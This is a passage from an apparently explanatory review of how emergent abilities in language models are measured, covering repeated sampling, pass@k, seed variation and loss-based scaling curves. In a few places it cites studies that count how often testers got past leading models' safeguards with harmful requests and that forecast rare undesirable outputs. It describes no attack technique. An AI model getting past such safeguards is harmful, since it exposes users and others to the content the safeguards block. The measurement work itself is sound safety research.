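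Hu and colleagues fitted only the average for each of the eight pattern tasks, reasoning that questions written to test one skill might vary little in difficulty. Separate curves for each question would show whether that is true. Until someone plots them, the five concave curves are evidence that the averages accelerated, but weaker evidence that the models' ability accelerated.

The bias in r/K can also bend a curve, because it inflates the scores of the weakest models most. The average effect is small. A straight line would appear to steepen by about 3% between success rates of 0.001% and 0.4% with r = 1, and by about 7% between 0.001% and 3% with r = 2. Luck in a 20-question test can distort the curve much more. True success rates of 0.001% and 0.01% differ by 0.22 in F, but if one early pass inflates the lower rate fivefold, the measured difference shrinks to 0.07, so the curve starts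 too flat and then seems to accelerate. Hu and colleagues added error bars by resampling the 20 questions, which captures some of this noise but cannot correct an estimate that is too high on average.

### What a rare pass is worth

PassUntil works only where guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out multiple choice. At very low success rates, lucky guesses matter even on free-form questions. A model that named films at random from a list of 5,000 would be right 0.02% of the time, which is 20 times the lowest rate the method is designed to detect.

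Hu and colleagues removed nine of their 50 film questions because the titles were common words, such as "It", that a model might write by accident. Large and small models had similar success rates on these questions. The team also removed three of the 50 date questions, whose answers could be copied from the prompt. Chance may still matter for the remaining date questions. If an answer lies within a month of a date in the question, a program that printed random dates from that range would pass about 1.6% of the time. The 2.4-billion-parameter model passed 0.35% of the time overall. Some of the models' progress may therefore be learning to write a plausible date in the right format.

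Programs that check answers also make mistakes. Code can pass the tests supplied with a problem but fail others, and a mathematical answer can be right for the wrong reasons. According to *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025), false passes in coding become more common as accuracy on a single attempt falls. The rare passes of the weakest models, which matter most for detecting hidden progress, are therefore the least trustworthy.

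Repeated sampling takes more answers as the success rate p falls, because reaching r passes takes r/p answers on average. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a 20-question test needs about two million answers per model even with r = 1. The error in each question's estimated success rate is then about as large as the estimate. Cutting that error to 10% of the estimate takes about 100 passes, or ten million answers per question. More answers don't reduce the error that comes from having only 20 questions.

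### Many attempts as a metric

Researchers can also treat repeated attempts as a metric in its own right. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single question with success rate p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The number of attempts, k, affects the model size at which an ability seems to emerge. Under the task scaling law with c = 10, α = 0.5 and N in billions, a model needs 208 billion parameters to have a 50% chance of solving a question in one attempt. With 100 attempts it needs 4 billion, and with 10,000 it needs 1.1 billion. Two studies of the same ability could therefore report that it emerges at model sizes about 50 times apart if one uses pass@1 and the other uses pass@100.

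Averaging over questions changes the shape of the curve. On each question, the probability of failing every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, but earlier studies had found that −log pass@k on whole benchmarks often falls as a power law, ak^(−b). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the questions with the lowest success rates. They checked this explanation on 128 competition mathematics problems attempted by the Pythia family and on 159 harmful requests that testers had used to try to get past the safeguards of leading models.

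The explanation takes one integral. If the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the average probability of failing k times is roughly:

∫ e^(−kp) p^(b−1) dp ∝ k^(−b)

The integral adds up exponential curves that decay at very different speeds. The model solves easy questions within a few attempts, so the remaining failures come increasingly from harder ones. When success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or about 1% after 100 attempts. A smaller b means that more questions have success rates near zero. At b = 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts.

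Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in k implies that the success rates have this distribution near zero. In their data, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had no such tail, because testers got past its safeguards on every request within the available attempts. Its failure rate fell faster than any power law. The curve from repeated sampling thus gives information about questions that a single-attempt score counts only as failures.

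Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, examined how the number of samples per problem, k, changes the relationship between performance and training compute. They tested checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition problems from MATH. They fitted −log pass@k as a power law in compute plus a constant floor. On the school problems, increasing k from 1 to 10,000 lowered the floor from about 2 to zero and raised the exponent from 0.12 to 0.38.

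A floor of 2 corresponds to a success rate of at most 14%, however much compute a developer adds. Since pass@k at high k shows no such ceiling, the plateau is weak evidence of what larger models can achieve. The harder MATH problems still had a floor of about 0.45 with 10,000 attempts, which corresponds to a ceiling of 64%.

More attempts did not extend the range of the forecasts. To predict the largest model's performance on the school problems from checkpoints trained with less compute, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues needed at least one checkpoint within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's compute for k of 1 or 100, and within a factor of about 30 for k of 10,000. Constants fitted only to checkpoints below that range were unreliable. Both factors are much larger than PassUntil's 2.5, but they come from a single model family. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also note that OpenAI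 had forecast GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval by extrapolating over about three orders of magnitude of compute.

### Estimating rare successes with fewer samples

Drawing 10,000 answers per question is too expensive for many tests, so researchers try to estimate pass@k at large k from small samples. The usual approach fits a straight line to log(−log pass@k) against log k and extends it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal errors, but these points all come from the same answers and have unequal errors. The slope at small k may also differ from the slope at large k. In their tests, the extended line often predicted success rates above 100%.

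Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates across questions follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it directly to the passes and attempts on each question. Like PassUntil, their method concentrates effort on hard questions, giving each new attempt to the question with the fewest passes so far and breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Of the methods they compared, theirs gave the forecasts closest to the results of 10,000 attempts per question on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. An earlier method from an overlapping team, which grouped the success rates into bins, consistently gave estimates that were too low at large k.

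The beta distribution cannot show that an ability is absent, because it gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero. Its forecast always climbs to 100% with enough attempts, even if the model could never solve some of the questions. The data could not show whether a rate was exactly zero either, since 10,000 attempts cannot measure rates below about 1 in 10,000. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) instead reduce the sampling by predicting each success rate from the model's overall ability and the question's difficulty. They tried this on 12 models and 120 questions and call the evidence preliminary.

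Studies of recent models usually sample far fewer answers than PassUntil does. *Blind Spots* (2026) gives models 32 attempts at each command-line task, to separate tasks that a model cannot solve from those it solves unreliably. On one benchmark, a 9-billion-parameter model called Tmax-9B trailed the stronger GLM-5.2 by 17.7 percentage points with one attempt and by 8.0 points with 32, so more than half of the one-attempt gap came from lower reliability. Tasks that a model fails all 32 times are harder to interpret, since its success rate on them could still be as high as 9%.

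*Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of words that models fail to produce, draws 20 samples per word and notes that a model that fails on all 20 could still have a success rate of up to about 14%. It therefore also tests whether the model can pick the right word from a set of options. A model that recognises a word it never produced has some knowledge that the 20 samples did not reveal.

When the output of interest is one specific text, a tester can read its probability directly from the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, to estimate how often undesirable outputs would appear after release. They applied PassUntil's double logarithm, with the sign reversed, to the probability of the output for each query. The ten highest values fell close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm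 of their rarity, and extending that line gave a forecast for a much larger number of queries. In forecasts for up to 90,000 queries, based on 100 to 1,000 test queries, the prediction for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs that are too rare to find by random sampling. In small transformers, importance sampling worked best. It searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. Repeated sampling and importance sampling both estimate how often a given model does something rare, but neither predicts how that rate will change in a larger model.

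## Does a jump survive retraining with a different random seed?

Using more questions and more samples makes one trained model's score more precise, but it doesn't show how much the score would change if the model were retrained with a different random seed. Most scaling curves have one training run per size, so a jump between two sizes may be due as much to random variation between the runs as to the difference in size. The most direct check is to train many models at each size with different seeds and compare the distributions of scores.

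### Hundreds of models at each size

Zhao and colleagues did this with small transformers on two tasks. In the addition task, the model wrote the digits of a sum in reverse order, with index marks to show which digits line up. In the counting task, it listed every number from one given number to another. Both tasks tested whether models could handle longer problems than they had trained on. The addition models trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested at 40, and the counting models trained on lengths up to 30 and were tested at 60.

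Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models per size for addition and 250 for counting. They made the models larger either by widening each layer with more attention heads or by adding layers. They scored each addition model by exact match on 64,000 problems, so the standard error of each score is at most 0.2 percentage points, far too small to explain large differences between runs.

Every addition model failed at the smallest sizes. At many larger sizes the scores were bimodal, with one cluster of runs near zero and another much higher. A model family looks emergent if the run at one size happens to fall in the low cluster and the run at the next size falls in the high one, and it looks smooth if the runs at successive sizes all fall in the same, gradually improving cluster. Using the same seed at every size doesn't make the comparison fairer, because the starting weights it produces in a small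 network have no meaningful relation to those it produces in a larger one.

### What one run per size would show

Suppose every run either fails completely or succeeds completely, and the probability of success at four model sizes is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A developer trains one model at each size, and the four outcomes are independent.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Success from the second size on | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 14.6% |
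| Success from the third size on | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 34.0% |
| Success at the fourth size only | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 22.7% |
| Failure at every size | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Success at every size | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 1.6% |
| A larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded | the remainder | 24.6% |

About 71% of such families show one clean jump, although the probability of success rises steadily. In another 25%, performance goes up and down, which a developer might report as an ability that larger models lose. If two developers use the same recipe and each sees a clean jump, the jumps will be at different model sizes 63% of the time.

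A clean jump in a single model family could therefore come from either a fixed threshold or a gradual rise in the chance of success. Repeating the training runs with different seeds can distinguish the two, because a fixed threshold would put the jump at the same scale every time.

### Mean, mode and the share of successful runs

Results for the same four model sizes look different depending on how a researcher summarises many runs. In the table below, successful runs score 100% and failed runs score 0%.

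| Probability of success | Mean score | Most common score (mode) | Wasserstein distance from the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 0 |

The mode across seeds jumps once more runs succeed than fail, while the mean climbs steadily. Zhao and colleagues found roughly this pattern on addition tasks. They argue that a published curve with one run per size usually resembles the mode, since a single run is most likely to land in the larger cluster.

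A mean score can rise because more runs succeed or because the successful runs score higher. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it scored above 20% on addition or 50% on counting, then tracked the share of successful runs and their average score. On the addition task, both rose gradually across the model sizes where the mode jumped.

As the networks got wider at a fixed depth, the mean score fell and then recovered. The share of successful runs did the same, but the successful runs themselves kept improving throughout. The mean fell because fewer runs learned the skill, which is why it matters to separate the share of successful runs from their scores.

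The Wasserstein distance, in the last column, compares whole distributions. For two sets of n runs, a researcher sorts each set by score, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on up, and calculates:

W₂ = √((1/n) Σ (a_i − b_i)²)

Here a_i and b_i are the paired scores. If every run in one set scores 50%, and the other set is split evenly between 0% and 100%, the means are identical but the distance is 0.5. Zhao and colleagues calculated the distance between each model size's score distribution and that of the largest model, to see where the distribution changed most.

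### Minimum capacity comes before the visible jump

The distance also fell sharply at two attention heads per layer in one series and at three layers in the other, the sizes at which successful runs first appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity a model needs to learn the task at all. The mode jumped only at a larger size, once most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

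The sharp fall in distance also limits how gradual the change can have been. When runs score either 0 or 1, the squared distance between two model sizes equals the difference in their shares of successful runs. A size at which no run succeeded would be 0.95 away from the largest size in the table, and a size at which a tenth succeeded would be 0.89 away, only slightly closer. A steep drop therefore implies that a sizeable share of runs began to succeed at about the same model size. The chance of success seems to have jumped from about zero before climbing gradually.

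For counting, minimum capacity and the visible jump were closer together, both falling between one and two layers. No one-layer model of any width could count to the longer test length, though all were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. With two layers, about 75% of runs succeeded, so a single run at each depth would usually have located the jump correctly.

Even hundreds of runs leave some doubt about minimum capacity. If none of 250 runs succeeds, the success rate could still be up to 1.2%. Training also stopped after 10,000 steps for counting and 30,000 for addition, so some failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

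### Clusters under continuous loss

Exact match can make steady progress look like a jump, so it could also have made one broad group of runs look like two. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the runs with continuous metrics. For one metric, they took the lowest probability the model gave to any correct token in each answer, then averaged these values over answers. They used the lowest probability rather than the average over tokens because one unlikely token can make a long answer wrong while barely lowering the average.

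The two clusters persisted in both tasks under this continuous metric and under another based on the largest loss in each answer. The failed counting runs were more spread out than under exact match.

A histogram can show two peaks by chance, so a claim of two peaks needs a significance test. Hartigan's dip test takes a single peak as its null hypothesis. The dip is the largest gap between the cumulative curve of the data and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025), a comparison of statistical measures, explains that the p-value is the share of many same-sized samples, drawn from a uniform distribution, whose dips are at least as large.

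The dip test needs many runs. When all scores are either 0 or 1, the dip is half the share of the smaller cluster. One success in ten runs therefore gives 0.05, which is the smallest dip that ten distinct scores can have, so the test would not detect the split. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), a study of small models trained to imitate larger ones, reports "bimodal collapse" from five seeds with accuracies of 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%. Those scores show how badly a single run could mislead, but they are too few and too evenly spread to establish two clusters.

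### From toy tasks to grammar and exam questions

Zhao and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on artificial English, with 80 seeds per setting. The models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a wrong rule, which moves the first one. For "The dog that can't swim does bark", the correct rule gives "Does the dog that can't swim bark?" and the wrong rule gives "Can't the dog that swim does bark?" On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model scores 100% if it always follows the correct rule and 0% if it always follows the wrong one.

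The three-layer models' scores formed a single cluster around 70%, because the models applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The dip test confirmed that the larger models' scores had more than one peak, and the clusters also appeared in the loss. The mean score might not show this change. If 70% of the six-layer runs had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their mean would have matched that of the three-layer models.

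Averaging doesn't always smooth out a jump either. When Zhao and colleagues varied the training data instead of the model size, the average score rose from near 0% to 80% once a tenth of the sentences that models had to copy favoured the correct rule.

Zhao and colleagues used the standard benchmark MMLU to test two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Because pretraining dozens of copies would have cost too much, they gave each copy new random weights in its last attention layer and its output layer, then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and exam questions. For each mixture, they made 80 copies of the smaller model and 20 of the larger.

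The copies again formed clusters. Failed runs scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so they had not learned to answer in the required format. The weak models formed additional clusters that were visible in loss but not in accuracy. However, the distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had one smooth peak, so a developer could not have told from it which runs would fail the exam.

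Other failures are easy to see in the perplexity. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models trained with different seeds. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. A developer would notice runs like those three and restart them, but might not notice clusters that don't show up in the training loss, so these can end up in a scaling curve.

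### How many seeds are enough?

The sampling formulas for test questions also apply to seeds, with each training run counting as one observation. The approximate requirements are:

| Aim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of at least one success, if the true probability is 0.1 | 29 |
| 95% chance of at least one success, if it is 0.05 | 59 |
| Estimate a probability near 0.5 to within 20 points | 24 |
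| Estimate a probability near 0.5 to within 10 points | 96 |
| Tell 0.3 from 0.6 with 80% power | 40 at each size |
| Tell 0.1 from 0.3 with 80% power | 59 at each size |

Three seeds, a common number in machine learning papers, are too few to estimate the success probability well. If all three fail, the probability could still be as high as 63%, and if all ten out of ten fail, it could be as high as 26%.

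Few developers can afford dozens of full training runs. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a suite of open models, put the cost of training that suite with 25 seeds at about 10 million dollars. Researchers therefore tend to repeat training only for the smallest model. *ReScraper* (2026), for example, uses five seeds per dataset at 400 million parameters and one at larger sizes, and describes this as common practice. Repeating only the smallest model works for measuring ordinary noise, but is most likely to fail for emergent abilities. A model below the minimum capacity for an ability fails with every seed, so results from the smallest model will suggest that seeds make no difference.

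### Evidence from full pretraining runs

The largest public set of repeated runs comes from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*. They added nine seeds to the original run at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for 50 runs in total. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. On most multiple-choice benchmarks, runs of the same size had similar accuracy. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs that had sudden spikes in training loss.

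These results don't rule out clusters on emergent abilities. On the harder tests, such as ARC Challenge, every model scored at chance, so no run had crossed a threshold. Also, the test for unusual runs was a score more than two standard deviations from the mean, which catches rare failures but misses clusters of similar size. If five of ten runs scored 0% and five scored 100%, none would be more than one standard deviation from the mean.

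Runs with similar average scores can also have different abilities. Van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the two tests they highlight, kappa settled at around 0.5, so runs with about the same accuracy often differed in which questions they got right. If a benchmark drew equally on 100 skills, and each run had an independent 50% chance of learning each skill, the total score would vary by only about 5 points from run to run.

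Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the same 50 runs on individual skills and found much more variation. In one task, the prompt gave a sequence and then repeated it without its last token, which the model had to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. The training step at which a run learned it varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, so the jump didn't depend on a harsh metric.

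This is the closest confirmation of Zhao's account in fully pretrained language models, but it is narrow. Baherwani and colleagues judged each skill mainly by a single prompt, because different prompts for the same task crossed the threshold at different times. When they used several copying prompts at 410 million parameters, only seven of the ten runs solved all of them. The skills are also elementary, and ten seeds give only a rough estimate of each success rate.

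At a larger scale, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. The data order was the same for all ten, so only the starting weights differed. The table compares the standard deviation between seeds with the standard error from the limited number of questions. Both are averaged over checkpoints and given in percentage points.

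| Benchmark | Mean final score | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| HumanEval | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| GSM8K | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| MATH | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, choosing the answer's text | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Madaan and colleagues note that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval for one model. But that interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it isn't directly comparable with the standard deviation across seeds. When both are in the same units, as in the table, seeds cause more variation than question sampling on MATH and on the standard version of MMLU.

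These standard deviations are all too small for the runs to have split into large clusters of failures and successes. But all ten models were still at chance on standard MMLU when training ended. In a separate 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on that test and the probability given to correct answers both jumped after about 800 billion tokens. Nobody repeated that run, so we don't know whether other seeds would have jumped at the same point. The ten-seed experiment measured the noise before the jump, when runs should also look alike under Zhao's account.

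In other repeated runs, average scores also varied less than their components. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores between 54.0% and 54.5%, while their results on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found that random variation could change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% at 1.3 billion parameters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. The seed may therefore matter less for an established skill in a large model than for one that a small model can barely learn.

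### Is replacing the upper layers the same as retraining?

The MMLU experiment could understate the effect of the seed because all the copies inherited most of their weights from one pretrained model. Their lower layers had already been trained on the same text in the same order, so the experiment leaves out any variation that arises earlier in pretraining.

The method could also overstate the seed's effect, because replacing the output layer with random weights erases the model's learned way of turning its internal state into words. The copies had to relearn this from a limited dataset. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that changing only the seed had a large effect when researchers adapted one pretrained model to a new task, especially with a small dataset. Some copies may have failed because of similar instability, which an ordinary pretraining run would not have.

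The MMLU result shows only that copies of a real language model can split into clusters on a well-known benchmark while their training loss looks uniform. It doesn't measure how likely a newly pretrained Qwen model is to fail the exam. Zhao and colleagues did train the addition, counting and grammar models from scratch, but those models are tiny. Allen-Zhu also warns that success on inputs longer than those in training is often unstable across seeds, and avoids such tasks for that reason. So the size of the split in addition and counting may not be typical of other abilities.

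### When there is only one large run

One successful training run proves that a model of that size can learn the skill with the recipe used, so the skill doesn't require a larger model. It doesn't show that the next run would succeed, since one success is compatible with any probability of success above about 5%. One failure is compatible with any probability below 95%, so it is almost no evidence about what models of that size can learn. A negative test for a dangerous ability may therefore clear the tested model, but not a retrained model of the same size. In their summary for general readers, Zhao and colleagues also warn against using a single model to judge what a given size can do.

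Developers can use the late checkpoints of a single run to estimate ordinary seed noise and judge which benchmarks are noisy. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the variation between models closely tracked the variation between late checkpoints of one run, with R² values of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. Late checkpoints can't show whether other seeds would produce a separate cluster of scores, because a run that has failed to learn a skill may keep failing at every checkpoint.

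Branching, which repeats only the last part of a training run, is another partial substitute for full retraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter run on three separate sets of data, and the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. The three branches shared the first 90% of their training, so any skill the run had learned or missed by then would probably be present or missing in all three. Branching earlier would test more of the effect of chance but take more compute.

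The remaining option is to train many seeds at smaller sizes, fit a curve to the share that succeed, and extend it to the large model. This gives a probability of success instead of a predicted score. In the four-size example, the odds of success rise roughly fourfold with each step, so the next size would have about a 97% chance of success. The smaller models have to be above the minimum capacity, or there will be no successes to fit. Even then the extrapolation can fail, as it would have in the counting task, where the share of successful runs fell before it rose again.

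## Should performance be plotted against size, compute or loss?

To train several models at the same scale, researchers need to agree on what scale means. A developer can improve a model by adding parameters, training it on more text, choosing better text or finding a more efficient training method. A scaling curve can show only one quantity on its horizontal axis, and the choice of quantity affects where an ability seems to appear and how suddenly.

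GPT-3's results on three-digit addition show how much the choice of axis matters. With fifty examples in the prompt, the score rose from 8.4% at 13 billion parameters to 80.4% at 175 billion. The table gives the share of the graph's width that this rise would take up if the axis ran from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest.

| Horizontal axis | Width taken up by the rise |
|---|---|
| Parameters, ordinary scale | 93% |
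| Parameters, logarithmic scale | 36% |
| Pretraining loss, if it falls as the parameter count to the power −0.076 | 30% |

On a linear scale, the rise looks like a long, gentle slope because the seven smaller models are squeezed together at the left edge. Researchers have good reason to prefer logarithmic axes, since loss falls by a similar percentage with each doubling of size. But saying that an ability appears "suddenly" means little without specifying the axis and a range on that axis.

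### What parameters and compute leave out

Parameter count doesn't reflect how much text a model learned from, and compute reflects the amount of text but not its quality. Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters scores higher on MMLU than GPT-3 with 175 billion, which Du and colleagues attribute to more training tokens and better data filtering. This makes the ability seem to decline with scale, whether it is plotted against parameters or compute. By the 6ND rule, GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, used about four times as much compute as the LLaMA model, trained on a trillion.

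The width of a jump also depends on how a developer scales the data. OpenAI trained all the GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, so the step from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters increased both size and compute 13-fold. If OpenAI had increased the data in proportion to the parameters, the same step in size would have increased compute 180-fold.

Leading developers seldom publish parameter counts or training data, so outsiders have to estimate compute, and their estimates can be badly wrong. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Plotting those models using the outside estimates would have placed them too far to the right, making their abilities seem to need more compute than they did.

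### Plotting ability against loss

Du and colleagues proposed plotting performance against pretraining loss, because loss reflects the combined effect of parameters and data. They redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. If loss is the right axis, models with the same loss should have the same ability, whatever their size.

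To test this, Du and colleagues trained the three models described earlier, the largest on 2.5 trillion tokens and the other two on 3 trillion each. All three used the same tokenizer, basic architecture and mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 tasks, six in each language. The tasks covered factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams and school mathematics.

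For each task, the points from all three models fell on roughly the same curve. A small model late in training performed about as well as a large model earlier in training if the two had the same loss. On eight tasks, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, the GSM8K mathematics problems and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose gradually.

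The turning point for MMLU and C-Eval also appeared with the continuous metrics described earlier. Du and colleagues didn't report the same check for the mathematics problems, which they scored by exact match, so that strict scoring could still explain the flat start on those problems. The agreement among the four thresholds is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the tasks are the same mathematics problems in different languages and the other two are similar kinds of exam.

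A loss threshold η corresponds to a threshold in model size. If the amount of data is fixed and the loss follows L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, the model size at which the ability appears is:

N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This conversion magnifies small errors. Suppose the floor L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.3. Thresholds of 2.25 and 2.15 would be hard to tell apart on a graph, but reaching the lower one takes a model about twice as large. If α is 0.1, it takes a model about seven times as large. A study can therefore find the loss threshold for an ability quite precisely and still give only a rough idea of the model size required.

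### Checkpoints are cheap but not independent

Du and colleagues had nearly 200 checkpoints from the three runs, while most model families provide only a handful of points. Checkpoints fill the gaps between model sizes because a model's loss passes through every intermediate level as it trains. If an ability appears between the final losses of two models, checkpoints of the larger one can show the loss at which it emerges.

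But 200 checkpoints are not 200 independent observations, because checkpoints from the same run share starting weights and data order, and each inherits almost everything the previous one learned. If neighbouring errors in a series have a correlation of ρ, a standard correction gives an effective sample size of n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where n is the number of checkpoints. For 70 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size is less than four.

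Strong correlations between loss and performance can be misleading, because almost everything that improves during a training run is correlated with everything else that improves. Du and colleagues report rank correlations of between −0.947 and −0.996 on the eight steadily improving tasks, but the number of tokens seen would also have a near-perfect rank correlation with performance within any one run. The better evidence for using loss is that the curves of performance against loss coincide for models of different sizes.

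A checkpoint saved after 500 billion tokens of a 3-trillion-token run is also typically worse than a model whose training was planned to end at 500 billion. As training proceeds, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and much of the improvement in loss comes near the end. Du and colleagues therefore trained another 28 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and between 33 billion and 500 billion tokens. These models also fell largely on common curves, but all 28 stayed close to chance on the four tasks with a threshold, so the evidence for the threshold itself comes from only three training runs.

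### From compute to loss to accuracy

If accuracy depends mainly on loss, a forecast can proceed in two steps. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first predict a model's loss on a task's correct answers from its parameters N and training tokens D:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

They then convert this task loss into accuracy with a sigmoid:

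Accuracy = a/(1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

In the first formula, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β set how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. In the second, accuracy moves between b and a + b, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. Since accuracy rises as loss falls, k is negative. Splitting the forecast keeps each formula simpler, because the smooth trend in scale is described separately from the bend that the metric introduces.

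Bhagia and colleagues estimated the constants from a "ladder" of small models that together used about 1% of the compute used for the target models. One target had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predicted accuracy was within two percentage points of the actual accuracy for both targets. On four other tasks, the average error was 6.9 points. Scores on the tasks with larger errors often fluctuated more between checkpoints.

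An error in the first step carries over into the second. It matters most at the midpoint of the sigmoid, where the curve is steepest, and barely matters near the top or bottom. If accuracy moves between 25% and 100%, an error of 0.02 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy at the midpoint by nearly four points when k is −10 and by about 15 points when k is −40.

The method needs small models that already perform above chance on the task. Bhagia and colleagues scored the text of each answer instead of asking models to choose a letter. Small models can do better than chance in that format, as the ten 7-billion-parameter models in the previous section did on MMLU. If every model in the ladder were on the flat part of the sigmoid, many combinations of midpoint and steepness would fit equally well. Even if the first step predicted the loss perfectly, the second could not reliably predict when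 accuracy would rise.

### When does equal loss mean equal ability?

Du and colleagues trained their models on the same data, so their result doesn't show that equal loss means equal ability in general. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the pretraining data determines how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on another text or a downstream task. Model size, training settings and the tokenizer generally had little effect, as did replacing a transformer such as Llama with Mamba's very different architecture.

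When two models trained on the same data have matching pretraining losses, a researcher can expect their losses on a task to be similar, even if their designs differ. Matching pretraining losses are much weaker evidence of this if the models learned from different data. Similar task losses don't guarantee equal accuracy, which also depends on the probabilities the models assign to wrong answers. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with the same pretraining loss performed differently after further training on a task.

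Du and colleagues' check on other model families mostly supports the use of loss. They took losses and scores from the published graphs of four LLaMA models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, and most points for six tasks lay on a common trend. The exception was the largest model early in training, which did worse than smaller models at losses above 1.8. Du and colleagues suggest that smoothing in the original graphs may have caused the discrepancy, but they had no checkpoints to test this.

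The text used to measure loss can determine which of two models has the lower loss. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 on web pages and 1.1 on computer code, while another has 2.2 on web pages and 0.8 on code. If less than 40% of the validation text is code, the first model has the lower average loss. Above 40%, the second does. Changing the validation text can therefore swap the models' order on the horizontal axis and reverse the direction of a curve drawn through them.

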